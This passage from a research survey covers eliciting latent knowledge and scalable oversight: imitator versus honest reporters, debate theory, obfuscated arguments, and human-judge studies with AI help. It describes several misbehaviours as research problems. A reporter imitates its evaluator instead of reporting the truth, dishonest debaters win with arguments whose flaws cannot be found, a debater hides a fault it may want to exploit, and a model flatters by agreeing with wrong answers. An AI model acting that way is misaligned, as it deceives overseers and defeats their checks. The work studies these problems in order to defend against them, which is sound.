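The reader objected that a reporter trained only on H₁ to H₁₀ has never seen H₁₀₀ and couldn't imitate it. They also suggested keeping the strong evaluator hidden by giving each training case a visible label, deliberately wrong about 10% of the time, and a trusted label that the model never sees. Training would reward the model for correcting the wrong labels and punish it for repeating them.

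Cotra answered with a thought experiment in which someone draws possible reporters at random from a barrel until one passes every test in training. That reporter could be an imitator of H₁₀₀, whether or not anyone showed it how H₁₀₀ thinks. Capable models often learn things that aren't explicit in their training data, and an honest reporter would have to do so too, because nobody can show it how to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. The builder must therefore show that gradient descent would find an honest reporter more easily than an imitator. Cotra acknowledged that the ladder might produce an honest reporter in practice, though she was somewhat sceptical.

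Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on small language models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. During training, each prompt includes a description of how good the feedback is. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model trained with, in the hope that the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had to mark a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as correct or incorrect. When the answer was wrong, the model received 1 point for marking it incorrect and s points for agreeing with the user, where s was the simulated evaluator's suggestibility score. Training used scores from 0.5 to 1.5, and the test used a label for a score of 0. Models trained without labels approved 47.9% of the false answers, and models trained with shuffled labels approved 47.6%. With correct labels,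 the average fell to 21.6%. Six of the nine training runs responded strongly to the labels, while the other three remained as sycophantic as before.

In the other experiment, a model learned from slanted political articles, each labelled with the direction of its slant. When Harris and colleagues asked it for unbiased writing, its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 82.0% but refused to answer more often. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, so the researchers treat the gain only as a sign of the direction of the effect.

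These results make it more plausible that a model can respond to the description of a better evaluator, but they don't show whether the model is being honest or imitating H₁₀₀. In the addition task, an honest answer earned more reward than flattery whenever s was below 1, which was half the training range, so the model was tested on continuing a pattern that training had rewarded. People can also check sums easily, whereas no evaluator on the ladder could have rewarded the truth about a memory fault that none of them knew about.

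### What correct feedback guarantees

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, express the dispute about labels mathematically. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs much like Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. An arrow into a decision node marks something the agent can observe when it decides. A variable is latent for a person who can't observe it directly, and people's feedback can't depend directly on variables that are latent for them.

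They separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, so for a question about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ:

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

The probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. With a 5.1% probability that the diamond is safe, the honest answer to "Is the diamond safe?" is "no", even if it turns out to be safe.

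Correct feedback rewards true answers, so it helps to produce honesty only if the agent's honest answers are also true. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent's best guesses are always right on questions it is in a position to guess correctly. Rewarding the truth on these questions therefore also rewards honesty. Better-informed labellers help because they can give correct feedback on more questions.

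The guarantee covers behaviour in training, and two further theorems limit what we can conclude from it. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" agent (one that acts optimally under any change in circumstances) will reproduce the evaluator's verdicts instead of answering honestly. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the method may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. This can happen if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the method does not select between agents that do equally well.

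In one example, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the labels fit both "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would think". These policies give different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorems make partial success in AI-assisted science look less reassuring. Better tools can turn a latent fact into an observable one, as when Johann Galle first saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846, after other astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Better understanding can help people interpret data they already have. For example, people watching a drone's laser scans may have the same data as the drone and still be unable to tell what shapes the scans represent. Both reduce the number of situations in which the evaluator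 goes wrong, but the last theorem applies as long as one such situation remains, and the invented example has up to 98.

The theorems are less discouraging than the paper's title. Friedl and colleagues prove that a method that doesn't favor any of several equally capable agents *may* produce the imitator, but they don't estimate how often this happens. Their result is close to a formal restatement of the problem of the two reporters. Gradient descent tends to find some solutions before others, and a developer could add penalties that depend on how a model computes its answers. The results for ideal agents also don't carry over directly to real ones. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of the weaker model's errors. But the theorems assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables,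 so even an AI that shared all our concepts could end up as an imitator.

Learnable mistakes have a partial remedy that takes less work than teaching people everything. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human label might be wrong. The labeller then gives a verdict only when they remain confident, and training penalises an answer only if it is clearly worse than an alternative. A critic could stop the vault's owner from labelling the bad plan "yes" by warning them about the camera's memory, without having to explain any transistor physics. If an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000, and ARC thought human labellers with good critics could reach such rates. Withholding a label removes the penalty on the direct translator but doesn't penalise the human simulator, so training again favours neither reporter.

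### Using the strategy anyway

ARC's researchers rejected AI-assisted science as a complete solution, but they would still use it. If they were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would push debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as they could to improve human understanding. They thought this, together with inputs designed to be tricky, "may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters".

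The developers would also vary the labels. Different people make different mistakes, so some reporters would learn from a small set of very careful labels and others from labels on the hardest cases that people could manage. Where possible, the developers would keep some of the labelled data from the predictor, so that it could not reliably infer how much its evaluators could detect. They would then train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on new cases will most likely fail by reporting what a person would believe, so Christiano and colleagues would trust an alarm that no person would have raised, even if only one reporter raised it. That reasoning would no longer hold if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

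If each of ten reporters had a 30% chance of detecting a given theft, and their failures were independent, all ten would miss it only 2.8% of the time. But the failures of reporters that learn from the same people are unlikely to be independent. If none of those people knows about the memory fault, all ten reporters may have learned to overlook it.

Some of the more optimistic people ARC had spoken to hoped that this would be enough until a better solution was found. They thought developers could train only AI systems whose work people can still break into understandable pieces, and use those systems to find that solution before anyone needs a more powerful predictor. ARC's researchers thought their practical measures could plausibly work in straightforward cases, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to contain learned optimisers, which are parts that themselves search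 for ways to reach a goal.

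## Debate as an aid to understanding and the problem of obfuscated arguments

ARC's strategy of AI-assisted science assumes that the assistants honestly report what they find. Debate is one method researchers hope could produce such assistants. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each gains by exposing the other's errors to a person who couldn't have found them alone. The owner of the vault could have two assistants argue about whether a plan leaves the diamond in place, then label the plan with the winner's answer. In theory, debate is extremely powerful if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Most of the later research is about how much weaker the method becomes when their computing power is limited.

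### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without running the debate.

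In one example debate, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have sided with Bob after his first statement and with Alice after her reply, so the debate continues until one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

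The debate follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, so neither debater lists everything that matters about the two places. Each debater attacks where they think the other is weakest. A debater who drops an argument and starts another loses, so Alice can't switch to Hawaii once Bali has beaten Alaska. If both sides play well, the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as the result of one game between two professionals is evidence to an amateur of who is the better player.

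Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

### What a judge could decide in theory

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this program can answer only relatively easy questions. It can also decide questions for which an AI system supplies an answer and evidence that the program can check. With two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, optimal play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount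 of memory, however long the computation takes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits her three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second group. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair, so Alice has to say which of the two is prime. She says 15. The judge, who has only had to add small numbers so far, sees that 15 is 3 times 5.

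Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds, although there are about 10³⁰ numbers to check. But in every round Bob has to know which half contains the lie. The theorem assumes he does, because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the result as a sign that the strength of the models, rather than that of the judge, might limit what people can supervise.

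### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe trials in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easier physics problem wrong, so that they would be attentive but still need the debaters' help.

Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater who doesn't know how the debate continued. Because the debaters were people and couldn't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. Dishonest debaters could also win by overstating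 their confidence. If the honest probability of a claim was 98% and the dishonest debater said 99.99%, the higher figure looked better 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of counting wins.

They found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can tell where the errors are.

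Suppose Alice argues that a plan leaves the diamond in place because none of its 100 commands interferes with the diamond or the camera. Her argument has one step for each command, and exactly one step is wrong. Bob knows from the predictor's forecast that the diamond will be gone, but he has no idea which command is responsible, so to him each step is 99% likely to be sound. If he has to pick one step to challenge, he will pick a sound one 99 times in 100, and Alice will look right to the judge. The judge would have to check 90 of the steps to have a 90% chance of finding the error.

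Bob could say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about 100 steps that are all correct. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have no errors or exactly one. If a randomly chosen step is sound, the probability that the whole argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.3%. After 50 sound steps it is 66.7%, and after 90 it is 90.9%.

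Obfuscated arguments are easy to build. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and argues for both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater then supports each of them in the same way with new statements. Every level doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one false, so seven levels give 128 steps, each with a 99.2% chance of being true.

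Barnes and Christiano believed that for every physics problem they had studied, they could build an obfuscated argument that the judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. Honest arguments were long too. Less than half of one contained around 30 claims, and the largest disagreement about any of its most detailed claims was between roughly 100% and 96%. The evidence is still thin. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

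Bob might also argue that the dishonest argument is suspicious as a whole. This could work for the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. Quick tests show that it isn't, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. However, the judge may accept that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so failing to find the factors is only weak evidence that the number is prime. In a physics debate, the expert's only reason for suspicion may be that the approach feels messier than others they have tried.

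This narrows the theoretical result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have only polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions whose proofs are short enough to write out and check in full, with some randomness allowed in the checking. An argument too large to search can still be trustworthy if it would take many wrong steps to make it invalid. The main fixes for debate rely on one of these two kinds of argument.

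### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which Alice must write out her argument in steps small enough for a human to judge. Bob reads all of it and points at a mistake, and the human checks only that step. In the vault example, "command 37 does nothing to the camera" is too hard for a person to judge. Alice might have to replace each such claim with 10,000 smaller ones, making a million steps. The theory assumes that Bob can predict how a human would judge any step, so he can find the bad one.

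If the complete argument has T steps, the honest debater does work roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. A dishonest claim that RSA-2048 is prime would fail, because dividing it by every possible factor would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps, more than anyone could write out.

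People don't always give the same verdict on the same step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider human judgements that vary at random. Alice then states how likely a person is to agree with each step, and if Bob objects, human raters vote on it. Small errors could add up over a long argument, so the result requires a limit K on the argument's sensitivity. If the probability of every judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K points. The number of human judgements grows with K² but doesn't depend on the argument's length. With the published protocol's constants, K = 1 would still require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although a tighter proof could probably reduce this a lot.

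The bigger limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that it requires a human-readable argument of manageable length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short in steps that an AI can judge but far too long to write out in steps that a human can judge. Debate was attractive because the debaters could explore small parts of such a long argument without writing out the rest, and doubly-efficient debate loses this advantage.

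### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exploration but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is, which also gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then divides that subclaim, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one directly. Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Bob's probabilities are checked against the human's judgement in the last round and against his own later probabilities in earlier rounds.

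Take the 100 steps with one error again. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each a 99% chance of being right. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if it is wrong, so her average gain is:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice can't find it either, so her obfuscated argument earns her nothing.

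But a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are right. An honest Alice who knows they are right gains only 0.01 from whichever step she picks, although Bob has changed the conclusion from certainly true to certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false. Dividing the argument into halves seven times doesn't help, because each division has ρ = 2 and the effect multiplies over seven levels to 2⁷, or 128.

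Arguments from many pieces of evidence do much better. Suppose a drug works if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so to deny the conclusion, Bob must give the supporting studies an average error probability of at least 26%. ρ is therefore about 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to be common in empirical science and legal argument. They also think it is reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain human judgements.

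Alice can win with a true claim only if she has a stable argument for it and can answer all its subclaims correctly. If she has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is right. An honest Bob can still beat false claims on average without stability, so the researchers say they need stability for usefulness, not safety. In an online discussion, one critic replied that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The critic said it had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was accepting the honest ones that look the same.

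The guarantee against false claims also has limits. It holds on average over many questions and assumes that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy. In the proof, Bob repeatedly consults Alice's strategy, so the result doesn't cover a Bob who has no access to what Alice knows. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that uses the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The computation Bob needs also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For q = 100, this is about 10⁹⁰, so in practice each claim can be split into only a few subclaims.

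An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the overall probability of each subclaim.

### How far a better protocol could go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same stable arguments. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice is lying and her argument has d levels, each with sensitivity at most ρ, one debate catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and an honest debater doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy.

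The table compares arguments with three levels, rounding ρ for the majority to 4.

| | All 100 parts must be true | A majority of 99 parts must be true, and 66 appear to be |
|---|---|---|
| False parts needed to overturn a claim | 1 | 17 |
| Sensitivity at each level (ρ) | 100 | 4 |
| Claims at the lowest level | 1,000,000 | 970,299 |
| Debates for each expected detection of a lie | up to 1,000,000 | up to 64 |

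Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better. For the single-level argument with 100 steps, being right 95% of the time, whether or not the argument is sound, takes at least 90 judgements, even with an honest Bob and a full view of the argument. A protocol that also used the workings of human judgement might avoid this limit, but they think it implausible that the known mathematical methods for this could apply to people. They also describe 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi that replaces the two debaters with a single prover. One of its methods has a similar requirement, that the result survive errors in a small fraction of the answers.

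### Correct verdicts and what the judge learns

A judge can reach the right verdict without understanding much. In the prime-counting debate, the judge learns that 15 isn't prime and that Alice was wrong, but has no independent reason to believe there are six primes below 16. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* sets a higher goal, that every answer people rely on should lead back to a case where a human fully understood why it was correct.

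For ARC's purposes, a verdict is enough to label a plan someone else has proposed. But an operator who wants to stage a new kind of tampering needs to understand the memory fault, and debaters might decide how much of it to reveal. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that several sets of true statements can support the same correct verdict. By choosing which statements to make and in what order, debaters can influence what else the judge learns and pursue their own aims. An assistant could win every debate honestly without ever mentioning a fault it might want to use later.

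### Knowledge that has no checkable steps

All these protocols require the debaters to justify an answer in steps that the judge can eventually check. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The vault's owner has a similar problem when the camera shows a false image. The debaters need to point to something else the owner can check, such as a test on a spare camera that reproduces the memory fault.

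Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from generalising over data. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could defend with an explicit argument a layperson could follow. An expert may have concepts that make the argument much shorter, but trust those concepts because of experience that can't be turned into steps. A model's judgement about which code will be hard to maintain might be similar, as might a prediction from a successor to AlphaFold about how a protein folds. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a related criticism of debate theory, which usually treats the AI's advantage over people as extra computing power. The paper argues that the theory should centre on learning.

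Suppose the predictor expects the diamond to disappear because of a thousand weak regularities in the commands. An argument from all of them could be quite stable, because no single one matters much. But to check that a regularity is correlated with theft, the judge needs cases in which people know what happened to the diamond, and people have no such cases for tampering they can't detect. The predictor's good record of predicting camera images doesn't confirm the correlation either, because those images look the same whether the diamond is there or not.

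Defenders of debate have several replies. Barnes and Christiano themselves find it plausible that much of what a model knows can be supported by a long argument whose individual steps people can understand, even if the model reached its answer differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematics and prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. Another defender argued online that models already apply some of what they learn on checkable questions to less checkable ones, so debate may only need to make that transfer more reliable.

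That last reply can succeed only if training on questions with known answers also improves honesty on questions without them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate in training with AI feedback, considers such oversight most valuable for "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check, but leaves those tasks to future work. Barnes and Christiano saw two options for important decisions that no small or robust argument can justify. Researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or find grounds to trust what models learn from data without verifying each answer by debate.

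## Experiments with human judges who have AI help

Irving and colleagues left open whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judge is a real person. Since 2022, researchers have tested debate and simpler kinds of AI help on people answering questions beyond their own knowledge. Help worked best when people could check for themselves what the AI showed them. In several studies, though, people would have scored at least as well by simply accepting the AI's answer.

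### The sandwiching design

To test whether help works, researchers need correct answers that the judges don't have. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting experts or anything experts have written. Experts grade the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound advice from a language model trained on both good and bad medical research. Their position is much like that of the vault's owner, except that experts can check the answers afterwards.

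In the full design, the researchers revise the method after each marking and try again. They want a method that works the first time, because nobody could mark the answers of a model that surpassed every expert.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with answer keys in place of experts. They hired ten people, five for each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that range from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and allowed five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant and then 100 different ones alone.

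On the exam questions, people alone got 57.2% right, the model at its best got 65.6%, and people with the model got 75.4%. On the stories, the figures were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Published estimates put experts at 90% on the exam questions and 93.5% on the stories, so the model's help closed a little over half of the gap between people alone and experts.

The results warrant caution. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each task because scores of 84% and 89% without help hardly fit a non-expert, which left four people per task. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which an overseer of a superhuman model never would. They became overconfident too. When the group's pooled answer to an exam question carried the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

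In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who talked to the model for more than one turn about an exam question were less likely to answer it correctly. They suspect that much of the gain came from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

A rough calculation estimates what people could score with that policy. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, a score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers. The model's answers without special prompting also happened to be right 57.2% of the time. Using them for the remaining 57% of questions gives a total of 75.6%, almost exactly what people scored with help. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72.0%, about five points less than people scored. The calculation assumes that the model is equally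 accurate on the questions people can't answer, and with only four people per task, the close match may be luck.

Still, the difference between the tasks fits what the participants reported. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. On the exam questions, they had no text to check, so all their evidence came from the model. They could ask it for facts and definitions, or clear the conversation and rephrase the question to see whether the model contradicted itself.

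### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Many early debate experiments used a hidden text, a story or article that the debaters could read but the judge could not, so the judge had to depend on them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate on QuALITY. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got a better result for debate by comparing it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the hidden-text setting, and that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues point out that consultancy had the opposite effect in Khan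 and colleagues' experiments, where judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker AI models as judges across many tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues later found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

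A hidden text gives the debaters this advantage, and it also makes their knowledge easy to pass on. If Alice misreports what a character did and Bob quotes the sentence that proves it, the judge understands at once. The vault's owner would be in the judge's position if a log recorded "camera memory overwritten" and the only problem was finding that entry among millions. In ARC's difficult case, quoting the list of commands wouldn't help, because the owner doesn't know enough physics to understand it. Success with hidden texts is therefore good evidence that debate can direct a judge's attention, but much weaker evidence that it can teach the judge a missing concept.

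### Subjects the judge doesn't know

Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that ordinary people would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, each of 192 people answered four questions with two options each, before and after talking to an AI model. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% that people would have scored by copying the model.

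Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate. This made no clear difference overall, but those participants did better when the model was wrong. Across both groups, people correctly overruled the model 72 of a possible 192 times. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, people found a contradiction in its replies, worked out the answer from them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that deceives competently, or on one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

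The second study gave people internet access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from the same subjects, with about 20 minutes of research per question. They saw the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and half of them also received a list of AI-generated questions to look into. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten other people who searched the web without AI help also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had it.

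The participants' confidence is more worrying than their scores, because after their research they believed the AI's answer more strongly than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people took any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. Paying some participants $15 for each correct answer did not remove the effect. The AI-generated questions may also have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

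Carro and colleagues had a better result with debate and no hidden text. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose between two statements. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant who argued for the wrong statement half the time, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% to 48.8%). A vote among several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting the judges discuss the debate first did not improve it further.

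*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of COVID-19 claims, found a similar pattern. Judges with mainstream or sceptical views became 6.9% more accurate after a debate and 1.3% less accurate after a consultancy.

These gains are real but modest. Carro and colleagues' participants went from below 50% accuracy, the level expected from random guessing, to just under 58%. Debate usefully corrected some misconceptions, but labels that are wrong about 42% of the time are too inaccurate for training a reporter.

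Model judges are also a poor guide to how people behave. In the COVID-19 study, models playing particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger model. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but every kind of oversight failed more often as the stronger model improved.

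Studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different things. A consultant that is wrong half the time is easy to beat, because anyone who trusts it completely scores 50%. Recchia and colleagues used *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers. Trusting that AI completely scored 75%. In mid-2025 they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. Open consultancy is the fairer comparison for everyday use, since a developer could just ask the model. But it rewards trust in a model that is usually right and honest, and ARC's problem is about cases where that trust would be a mistake. For those cases, the judges' score on questions the AI gets wrong matters more than their average score.

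### Combining human and AI ratings

If people and models make different mistakes, a developer might use each where it is stronger. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind by having an AI rater and human raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers were factually accurate. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least sure, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human vote was 71.3% accurate. Using the human vote for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

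The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Showing its search results and selected quotations raised the average rater's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other form of help made a significant difference. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong, so the effects cancelled out. Showing them two AI analyses that supported opposite verdicts avoided this excessive trust, but they did no better than without help. When raters saw only quotations and decided by majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

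Quotations worked for the same reason as in the story task. A rater can read a sentence from a web page and decide whether it supports a claim without relying on the AI's conclusion.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reported less success on a wider range of tasks. The project, whose senior authors include a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about topics such as deceptive behaviour by AI models, unsafe plans, bias and factual accuracy. Groups of three people without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The people were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have scored 78.0%.

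Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Help also made people's answers more like the model's. In one condition, the model offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the share that people got right fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another condition, which used Gemini, the model split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. On questions that Gemini got wrong, the share that people got right fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

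In one of the datasets, people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe, which is close to the vault owner's job. They correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help, although they judged safe plans more accurately with help. Shi and colleagues didn't run the conditions as a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

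The table sets the human scores beside what the AI scored alone.

| Study and task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, short conversations | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, web research | 73% | 75% | 74% |
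| Jain and colleagues, uncertain sentences, quotations shown | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, three candidate answers | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |

People with AI help beat both people alone and the AI alone in three of the six rows. In two of those rows, they could check what the AI said against a text, and in the third, which used exam questions, they could use what they already knew.

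Sending uncertain cases to people also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, a weakness that these studies could not show. The human simulator is confidently wrong about the diamond, so a system that went by confidence would accept its answer without consulting the owner.

### What a model can detect and what it can explain

An assistant may also have trouble putting what it knows into words. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied models that write critiques for human evaluators and pointed out a gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it can explain. A model might recognise that a summary is bad without being able to point to the sentence that makes it bad, and Bob has the same difficulty with an obfuscated argument.

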